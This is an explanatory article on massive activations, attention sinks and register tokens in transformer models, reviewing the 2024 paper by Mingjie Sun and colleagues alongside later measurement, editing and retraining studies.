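# Mingjie Sun on massive activations, attention sinks and registers in vision transformers

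## Attention sinks, register tokens and the 2024 paper that linked them

Massive activations are a few numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, that grow thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. They tend to occur at the few tokens that receive most of the model's attention, which researchers call attention sinks. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on those tokens, and that the two together act as a built-in constant. They also argued that register tokens, introduced in image models the year before, serve the same purpose.

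### What passes through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries, called features. Together the lists form a table called the hidden state, with one row per token and one column per feature. Each number in the table is an activation.

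The table then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a New York University paper whose first author is not the Sun of the 2024 paper, write out the computation for the Llama family. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Every block does the same thing with its result:

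new hidden state = old hidden state + block(normalized old hidden state)

The hidden state is a running total, often called the residual sum. A large number that one block adds stays in the total until a later block adds its opposite.

Normalization rescales a row before it enters a block. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root mean square of its row. The model normalizes only the copy that enters the block, then adds the block's output to the unnormalized total. This layout, called pre-norm, is the usual one in large language models, and it lets a huge value persist in the total while the blocks receive only moderate numbers. A huge value also causes normalization to shrink the other entries in its row to almost nothing. For example, if one entry in a row of 4,096 features is 2,600 and the rest are about 0.2, the root mean square is about 41. The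 large entry then becomes 64 and the others roughly 0.005, so the block in effect receives a row with only one nonzero entry.

Attention blocks contain several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each normalized row by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself (a language model blocks attention to later tokens) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The resulting score is the attention logit. Softmax then turns the logits x₁ … xₙ into shares:

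pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The head's output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each weighted by its share.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

Softmax attention weights always sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits. If ten tokens all have a logit of −10, each gets a tenth of the attention, just as it would if all the logits were +10. So a head that responds to opening brackets, for example, has no direct way to contribute nothing when the text contains no brackets. MIT Han Lab's 2025 retrospective, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, quotes Evan Miller's description of softmax as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

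A head's output can be close to zero if one token receives most of the attention and has a short value vector. For example, if one token has a logit of 0 and 99 others have a logit of −8, the token with the logit of 0 receives about 97% of the attention. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured something like this in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens.

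Attention sinks got their name from work on an engineering problem. A chatbot stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the conversation. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the model's predictions then break down as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 is the uncertainty of a choice among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158.07 with a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

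Attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B suggested why. Above the bottom two layers, its heads put heavy attention on the first token across sentences. To test whether the opening words mattered or the model had learned to use their position regardless of the words there, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words, so position explains most of the effect. They named such tokens attention sinks. The lab's retrospective traces the word "sink" to graph theory, where it means a node that receives flow and passes none on.

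In their explanation, softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the model learns during training to put the unneeded attention on a particular token. The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every token in the sequence can attend to. Evicting it from the cache removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which inflates the attention weights of the remaining tokens.

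The damage varied a good deal between models. With no initial tokens in the cache, perplexity was 17.90 for Falcon-7B, 460.29 for MPT-7B and 3,359.95 for Llama-2-7B. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four initial tokens, but in their own results one was enough for Falcon, MPT and Pythia-12B. Only Llama-2-7B kept improving markedly, from 11.88 with one to 9.59 with four. They suspected that models spread the job over several tokens because their training text had no consistent opening token, and they tested this by training three small models of 160 million parameters from scratch:

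- A standard model, which had a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token in the cache and 18.05 with two.
- A model whose training samples all began with the same learnable "sink token". It reached 18.01 with that token alone.
- A model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which lets a head hand out less than a full unit of attention. This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros.

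The last of these fits poorly with the softmax explanation. If the sum-to-one rule fully explained sinks, a model without that rule should work about as well without its initial tokens. But this model's perplexity went to 29,214 without them and was still 19.90 with one. A possible reason is that the added term has a fixed logit of zero, so a head can use it only by pushing every real logit well below zero. Gu and colleagues provide better support for the softmax explanation. They trained models with sigmoid attention, which scores each token independently with no normalization, and found no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters. They conclude that softmax is at least part of the cause, which seems about right.

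The idea has since reached production in OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025, which include a learned number in each head's softmax that can absorb attention. According to the MIT Han Lab, OpenAI credits the streaming work for this in the model card.

### Registers, and the four claims of the 2024 paper

Something similar happens in vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large models turn uninformative background patches into high-norm tokens, whose feature vectors are about ten times as long as the others. They hypothesized that the model uses these tokens to store information about the whole image. They then introduced register tokens, which are extra learnable tokens that the model processes alongside the patches and drops at the end.

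Sinks and registers both appeared in the autumn of 2023, with different explanations. The paper that linked them came out on 27 February 2024. Its first author, Mingjie Sun, was then at Carnegie Mellon University. The other authors were Xinlei Chen and Zhuang Liu, at Meta AI Research, and J. Zico Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI. They gave a talk on it at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, and published the full version at COLM 2024, the first Conference on Language Modeling. All four share credit for the claims below.

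"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" begins by showing that massive activations occur in many language models. It lists 25 models from eight families, including LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2. In each model, the activations appear in very few fixed features and at a few tokens, mostly the first token and, in some models, punctuation or words with little meaning.

The second claim is that the values function as fixed biases. A bias is the b in y = Wx + b, a term that stays the same whatever the input x. On this view, a massive activation carries almost no information about the text, but the model depends on it much as it depends on its learned parameters.

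Third, massive activations concentrate attention on the tokens that carry them. Those tokens then add a nearly constant vector to the attention output of the other tokens, which acts as an implicit attention bias. In the earlier streaming work, Xiao and colleagues had explained why some token has to take the surplus attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues add a compatible account of what sets that token apart. They report that in LLaMA2-7B the first period or line break also draws heavy attention, as long as it carries massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as the usual explanation for attention sinks.

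The fourth claim extends these findings to vision transformers. Many of them, though not all, have massive activations, and in models with registers, the registers also act as biases. This conflicts with the idea that registers collect information about the image, because a constant bias cannot carry information about any particular image.

### What counts as a massive activation

The paper gives a definition that its authors call loose. An activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. Their main example is LLaMA2-7B reading a short sentence. The hidden state then holds about 40,000 activations, which corresponds to some ten tokens with 4,096 features each. The largest has a magnitude of 2,622, the median is 0.2, and at most four of the 40,000 qualify as massive. The authors list the top magnitudes for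 three models:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 46 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 183 | 0.3 |

LLaMA2-13B has an obvious gap after the second value. The values in the other two models decline more gradually, and the fifth value in LLaMA2-7B, at nearly 800 times the median, is arguably a borderline case. The exact count of massive activations therefore depends somewhat on where one draws the line, though the very largest values count either way.

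Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, a kind of large value that researchers already knew of in language models. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered them while trying to store models in 8-bit numbers, where one large value coarsens the scale for all the rest. They defined an outlier feature as a whole column of the hidden state that reaches a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six features.

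A massive activation is a single value, for one feature at one token. Massive activations are far larger than typical outlier values and occur at only a few tokens, whereas an outlier feature is large across many tokens. Removing either seems to have similar effects, which is one reason to check that they are distinct. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier features to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000% and the largest attention shares fell by more than 20%. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied a slightly stricter version of the older definition of outlier features to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 and 25 outlier features respectively, none of which had massive activations. This is good evidence that the two are distinct in these models, though both models come from one family.

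### What measurement, editing and retraining can show

Measuring a trained model can show that the tokens with massive activations also collect the attention, but it cannot show whether one phenomenon causes the other or something else causes both. Shangwen Sun and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier work had established this overlap but left the causal relationship unclear.

Researchers can test whether a trained model depends on a value by changing it partway through the computation, letting the rest run as normal and looking at the output. The cache experiment on Llama-2-13B was a test of this kind. Removing the first tokens raised perplexity from about 5 to over 5,000, which leaves little doubt that the model relied on them. But this doesn't show that a language model has to work this way. Every layer of Llama-2-13B learned its weights with those tokens in place, so removing them could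 break the model even if a different design would never have used them.

To find out whether a model had to learn the feature at all, researchers change the design, train a new model from scratch, and check whether the feature comes back and whether performance suffers. The 160-million-parameter model with a sink token was a small example of this. It did as well as the standard model and no longer needed several ordinary tokens as sinks. For massive activations, the corresponding test gives each attention head an explicit bias, an extra learnable key and value that do not depend on the input. These tests take a lot of compute, so researchers run them on a reduced scale. The GPT-2 models in the 2024 paper were each trained on about 2 billion tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, still substantially fewer than the original Llama models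 had, and their results could in principle change with longer training.

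## Measuring and altering massive activations in trained language models

### Where massive activations sit

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran language models on 100 text sequences of 4,096 tokens each and recorded the hidden state after every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations were always in features 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Most texts therefore had four massive activations, and a text with no period or line break had two. In LLaMA2-13B they were in features 2100 and 4743, at the first token only, whatever that token was.

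In GPT-2 and MPT, massive activations occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, they also occur at delimiters and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that such tokens are suitable places to store a constant, because overwriting a period, for example, loses little information.

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They start at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, and build up more gradually in Phi-2 and the OPT models.

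Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, studied 18 models and found less regular patterns. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occur at meaningful words such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models they keep growing with depth instead of levelling off, and OLMo-2-7B has none. In the models that have them, massive activations are always few and confined to a few fixed features.

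The BOS token, a special token that many models expect at the start of a text, also affects whether and where massive activations appear. Mingjie Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. Adding it didn't change the locations in the two smaller LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral-8x7B some massive activations moved to it. Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without the token, and found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it.

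### Setting them to zero or to their mean

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,556.8 over the 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141.0. The second largest averaged −1,507.0, with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. For an activation of median size, the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

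To test whether the models need these values, Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear. In one version they set the massive activations to zero. In the other they set them to their means, which they had computed on different text from the test data. They then measured perplexity, along with average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests that the models took without worked examples:

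| Model | Edit | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests offer two options and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing at most four numbers therefore leaves LLaMA2-7B no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their means is more informative than zeroing them, because it removes any information the values could carry to later layers about the particular text, yet the models perform just as well. For this reason, the paper calls massive activations biases.

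Owen and colleagues repeated both edits on their larger set of models, with the BOS token included. A selection of their WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
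| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B changed by less than 1% under either edit. So the claim that the values are effectively constant holds up well, but only some models need them. If setting the values to zero barely affects a model, setting them to their mean reveals little about what they do, because most other numbers would probably have little effect too. The mean edit is good evidence for the bias reading only in models such as LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, where zeroing the values ruins performance.

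Owen and colleagues found no clear marker that separates the models that zeroing harms from those it barely harms. They saw that zeroing tends to do more damage where the values jump up early, stay flat and drop sharply at the end, though Gemma-7B is an exception. Some models may be barely harmed because the values are zeroed only once. In Falcon-2-11B, which is one of these models, the largest values rise in several steps across the middle layers, so later layers could rebuild what the edit removed.

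### How an early layer produces them

A sudden jump in one layer suggests a specific piece of machinery, and several papers from 2026 have located it in the feed-forward block. In Llama-style models, this block takes a token's normalized row h and computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) × W_up · h)

where the W's are learned matrices and × multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Each entry of the product is a neuron, and W_down determines which features it writes to.

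If SiLU passes its input through unchanged, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of h, so its output can grow with the square of h. Shangwen Sun and colleagues showed that for the features with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, the whole block comes down to roughly

output for feature k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here s is a direction in the space of 4,096 features and λₖ is a large constant. All the affected features share nearly the same s. If a token's row points along s, the token therefore gets huge values in all of these features at once, in fixed proportions. Otherwise, its values in them are close to zero.

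In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the massive activations, and in LLaMA2-13B, the feed-forward block of layer 4 does. These are the layers where Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw the values appear. Later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same features, so the values persist in the running total. Near the end of LLaMA2-7B, in layer 31, another feed-forward block cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

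The first token points along s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. All its attention goes to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, this matrix turns almost any token toward s. They put every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random starting values. In later positions, the same vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks turn toward s in a similar way, because several early heads make them attend mainly to themselves.

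In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that attention normally averages over several tokens, which pulls each token's result toward a common mean, and that the first token escapes this. To test the idea, they blocked the token at index 10 in LLaMA2-7B from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new attention sink. Scaling up the chosen token's distance from the mean also made it a sink, but scaling up its whole output by the same factor did not.

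When Gemma-7B is run without a BOS token, the first word of a text still attends only to itself, but no massive activations appear. In the Gemma family, the token's identity seems to matter as well as its position.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reached a similar conclusion about the feed-forward block from a case study of Qwen3-4B, but found that the RMSNorm just before it also contributes. RMSNorm multiplies each feature by a learned scale factor, and in layer 7 of this model the first token is strongest in the features with the largest factors. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. Their claim that a single layer is always responsible is probably a little too strong, since Shangwen Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B.

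*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* disputes the derivation of the squared formula, which assumes that SiLU changes its input very little. If so, SiLU's input and output for the first token would have a cosine similarity and a length ratio close to 1. In LLaMA2-7B these are 0.97 and 0.81, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they are 0.23 and 0.16. Of the six models in the paper, only LLaMA2-7B roughly meets the condition. The correction is fair, although Shangwen Sun and colleagues presented the formula for LLaMA2-7B and noted that other models differ in the details.

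The paper instead proposes that one feature of the normalized input, feature 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, acts as a switch. In one example, this feature was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. When the researchers fed the block random numbers, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in feature 894, but not if it was in either of the two other features they tried. They also prove that as the value x of any one feature grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. This holds even if SiLU shuts off some neurons, because the rest still produce the square.

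Although the two accounts are in dispute, both end with quadratic growth along one learned direction, and they differ mainly on whether that direction is a single feature. In LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues traced the amplification to neuron 7890, which writes to feature 2533, one of the two features in the 2024 paper. The gating-channel paper separately lists the same neuron as one of the two dominant ones.

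### From a huge value to an attention sink

The next attention block receives a normalized copy of the row. With the average values for LLaMA2-7B, the first token has two features at 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 and another 4,094 at around 0.2. Its root mean square is

√((2,556.8² + 1,507.0² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

Dividing by this gives 55.1 and −32.5 for the two large features and about 0.004 for each of the others. An ordinary token's values are all around 0.2 before this step and around 1 after it. Normalization therefore makes the first token's other features more than 200 times smaller than those of an ordinary token.

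Normalization also removes differences in size between sink tokens. In the short sentence from the 2024 paper, the two largest magnitudes (2,622 and 1,547) have a ratio of 1.69 and the next two (802 and 477) have a ratio of 1.68, so the two pairs presumably belong to different tokens. Normalization turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7, even though the first pair was about three times as large. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between such tokens approaches 1 after the early feed-forward block.

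Each head then multiplies the row by its key matrix. Only two entries in the row are large, so the key is about 55.1 times one row of that matrix minus 32.5 times another (leaving out the learned scale factors). The key is almost the same for every text and stays within one or two of the head's 128 dimensions, so queries can easily align with it. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads they don't, and attention depends on the content of the text.

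Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that, from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onward, attention logits between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those for keys with massive activations are slightly positive. After softmax, the tokens with massive activations therefore receive most of the attention.

The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Gu and colleagues measured these parts separately in LLaMA3-8B and found that the first token, despite its huge activations, had a much shorter key than average. It still won attention because the angle between its key and the queries was small enough to more than offset the short length. The logits in LLaMA2-7B also suggest that the angle matters, since only the angle can change the sign of a dot product. RMSNorm on its own gives every row the same length, so the key's shortness must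 come from learned weights.

A stronger test of whether massive activations can produce sinks is to remove them and see whether the attention moves. The gating-channel paper did this in LLaMA-3.2-1B by overwriting feature 894 of the first token, which normally receives an average of 0.89 of the attention in the next layer. Setting the feature to −7.5 or lower eliminated the massive activations and reduced that share to about 0.46. Some of the 0.46 is an effect of the measure, which includes the first token's attention to itself. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would score 0.29.

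This is good evidence that massive activations cause much of the concentration in this model, but this feature doesn't seem to trigger it alone. The share stayed at 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5, a range that includes the values ordinary tokens have in this feature, so other features of the first token must help trigger it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* supports the causal claim over a wider range of models, from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Its experiments, including targeted removals, link extreme values at the BOS token both to sinks and to a compression of the hidden state in the middle layers.

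### What the sink adds to the other tokens

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so one can split it into the part from sink tokens and the part from all the rest. If C is the set of sink tokens and pₖᵢ is the share of attention that token k gives to token i, then

outputₖ = Σ_{i in C} pₖᵢ vᵢ + Σ_{i not in C} pₖᵢ vᵢ

Mingjie Sun and colleagues computed both parts in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where C contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for every token. At the same layer, it also looked much the same across four other prompts. This nearly constant sum is called the implicit attention bias because the model's attention blocks have no explicit bias parameter.

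*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites further support from KVSink, a method for compressing the key-value cache. KVSink's developers calculated the first sum for every token and found that the results had high cosine similarity to one another in every head with a sink. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a head has one sink token, the sum is always a multiple of that token's value vector, and the cosine similarity is 1 however much the attention varies. The comparison across different prompts is stronger evidence.

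Gu and colleagues measured short value vectors at the first token of LLaMA3-8B, so this bias may add little. They describe the sink as a key bias, which absorbs attention without contributing much to the result, and they also tested this reading by retraining. The sink could still add a constant vector, since that vector can be close to zero, but then its main effect would be to reduce what the other tokens contribute.

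That effect isn't constant. Suppose one token gives the sink 90% of its attention and another gives it 97%. The sink's contribution differs by only 8%, but the share left for everything else falls from 10% to 3%. An ordinary bias b can't do this, because it adds the same amount for every token and doesn't change the other terms. The survey mentions work that describes sinks as context-dependent scaling factors, which captures this part of their role better than "bias" does.

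*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, explains both effects as ways to limit how much attention mixes information between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens hard to tell apart. According to the paper, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens by taking up their attention, and massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. The normalization example suggests how massive activations do this. A token that all the others attend to would otherwise spread its content through the whole text, but normalization leaves hardly any of that content to spread.

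If this is right, a model should be able to keep its sinks without massive activations, as long as something else stops the sink's content from spreading. The paper reports an intervention of this kind, in which removing the sink token's value vector was enough to restore the attention sink while massive activations were entirely suppressed.

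## Training language models with an explicit attention bias and other changed designs

### An extra key and value in every head

If a model develops massive activations because its heads need somewhere to put surplus attention, then building such a place into each head should make them unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every head two extra learnable vectors, a key k′ and a value v′, that do not depend on the text:

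Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The softmax now runs over one more entry than there are tokens. For a token with query q, the head's output is

output = Σ pᵢ vᵢ + p′ v′

where p′ is the share of attention that goes to the extra key, and the logit behind that share is q · k′ / √d. This pair is the explicit attention bias, which later papers call KV bias.

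Suppose a head finds nothing relevant in ten tokens and gives each a logit of −3. In a standard head each token still receives 10% of the attention. If the extra key has a logit of 2, it receives

e² / (e² + 10e⁻³) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.50) ≈ 94%

and each token gets about 0.6%. With a v′ close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing.

Softmax-off-by-one, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, is the special case in which k′ and v′ are both zero. It adds 1 to the softmax denominator, the same change that Xiao and colleagues had tried. In the same example, the extra entry has a logit of 0 and gets 1 / (1 + 0.50), or about 67%, of the attention. For it to get 94%, all ten ordinary logits would have to fall to −5.

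### The original GPT-2 test

Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps each: a standard one, one with a learnable sink token at the start of every training sequence, and one with the explicit attention bias. All three scored 3.04 on validation text. The paper labels this number a perplexity, but it looks like a cross-entropy loss. Exponentiating a loss of 3.04 gives a perplexity of about 21, which is plausible for a small GPT-2, whereas a perplexity of 3.04 would be well below the 5.47 that the much larger LLaMA2-7B reached on WikiText.

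Only the model with the explicit bias had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth, and most of its attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer. Adding a sink token didn't eliminate massive activations, probably because the token passes through the layers like any other. The model still has to make the token's hidden state unusual enough to produce a distinctive key in every head, whereas k′ gives each head that key directly.

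Three other changes failed to remove massive activations:

- Softmax-off-by-one.
- An extra entry in every query and key, which the model learns for each position instead of computing it from the text.
- A learned vector v′ added straight to the head's output, with the attention shares left alone.

The last failed design is the most informative because it gives each head a constant vector, which is what sink tokens supply according to the 2024 paper, yet massive activations still appeared. This suggests that the model mainly lacks a place to put attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues noted that they had tested only a small GPT-2 because they lacked computing power, and they left larger models to future work.

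### Separating the key from the value

Gu and colleagues tried the key and the value separately, in Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. To compare designs, they needed a way to count sinks. For each head, they average the share of attention that token k receives from itself and from every later token:

αₖ = (Aₖₖ + … + A_Tk) / (T − k + 1)

Here Aᵢₖ is the share of its attention that token i gives to token k, and T is the number of tokens. A head has a sink at token k if αₖ exceeds 0.3, and the sink metric is the percentage of all heads in the model with a sink there. They used 100 sequences of 64 tokens, for which even attention would give the first token an average of about 0.07. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

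| Design | Sink on the added token or key | Sink on the first ordinary token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learnable sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | Yes |
| Learnable key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Learnable key, zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | No |
| Learnable value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | Yes |

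A learnable key with a zero value worked as well as the full bias, while a learnable value on its own had almost no effect. Since a zero key had also failed in GPT-2, the learnable key seems to account for the bias's effect. In a later talk, *Demystifying Attention Sink in LLMs and its Applications to Architecture Design*, Gu suggested that the zero key of softmax-off-by-one may already be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 result.

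Gu and colleagues also fixed v′ at various lengths to see whether heads would still use the extra key. With v′ at length 1, 70.03% of heads had a sink on the extra key. With v′ at length 20 and pointing the same way, only 1.51% did, while 25.88% had a sink on the first token, and massive activations returned. The loss hardly changed. Heads apparently use the extra key only if attending to it adds little to their output. This fits better with the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing than with the idea that it supplies a useful constant.

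The same models give cleaner evidence on the role of softmax. With sigmoid attention, the sink metric was 0.44%, but dividing the sigmoid scores by their sum brought it back to 30.24%. At one billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid attention cut the metric from 45.11% to 2.46% and removed massive activations, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. (For the unnormalized models, the metric uses scores rescaled to sum to one.)

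### A failed replication at one billion parameters

Owen and colleagues tested the explicit bias with much more training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens and Llama-style models with one billion parameters on 100 billion, and put a BOS token before every document. In GPT-2, the bias greatly reduced the largest activations, as it had in 2024. But throughout training, the model with the bias did worse than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The bias may therefore have slightly hurt performance in the original experiment too, even though the validation scores were equal.

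In the one-billion-parameter model, the bias did not reduce the largest activation at all. Owen and colleagues then tried two other remedies, alone and in combination. Target Variance Rescaling rescales the weights during training to keep their variance near a set value. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization step with a tanh function, which squashes every number separately. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks:

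| Design | Largest activation | Median | Largest ÷ median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Explicit bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Explicit bias + variance rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh + variance rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

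With the bias alone, the ratio is well below 1,000, so on a strict reading of the definition the model no longer has massive activations. Owen and colleagues still count this as a failure, which seems right, since the ratio fell only because the other values grew. Accuracy also fell by an average of 0.7 points, but this could easily be chance. Scores fell on HellaSwag, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge but rose slightly on three of the other four tasks.

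Adding variance rescaling to the bias reduced the largest value to 158 and kept accuracy above the baseline. The accuracy gain seems to come from the rescaling, which gave even higher accuracy on its own. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens, or on the extra key, with every remedy.

It is unclear why the bias worked for Gu and colleagues but not here. Both used Llama-style models, so that design alone can't explain the difference. The BOS token may have contributed, because it gives the model a familiar token to turn into a sink. In the one-billion-parameter model, the extra key drew most of the attention only from layer 3 to layer 6, and then attention returned to the BOS token. But the GPT-2 models also had a BOS token before every document, and the bias worked in them.

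Part of the disagreement could come from the measure. Gu and colleagues compared the length of the first token's row with the average length of the other rows, so growth in the other rows makes massive activations look smaller. The bias in the larger model would look like a partial success by such a relative measure. The remaining differences are the training data and the size of the models, one of which is about 17 times larger than the other. Size seems the most likely cause, but confirming this would require training models of several sizes on the same data with the same opening token.

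### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

The explicit bias removes massive activations by giving attention another destination. Shangwen Sun and colleagues asked whether sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. They changed one part at a time in a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters and used Gu and colleagues' metric to count sinks:

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
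|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key version | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Input-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

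Sandwich normalization applies RMSNorm to a block's output as well as its input, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. The query-key version applies the input normalization only to queries and keys. Its largest activation is below 100, so it has no massive activations by the usual definition, yet it has nearly as many attention sinks as the standard model.

Dynamic Tanh is a more direct test of the account in which a huge value shrinks the rest of its row during normalization, because it treats every number separately and so can't produce that effect. The model with Dynamic Tanh still had more sinks than any other in the table, and Owen and colleagues also found that attention stayed concentrated without normalization. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, and the usual one in pre-norm models, but models that can't use them form sinks in another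 way.

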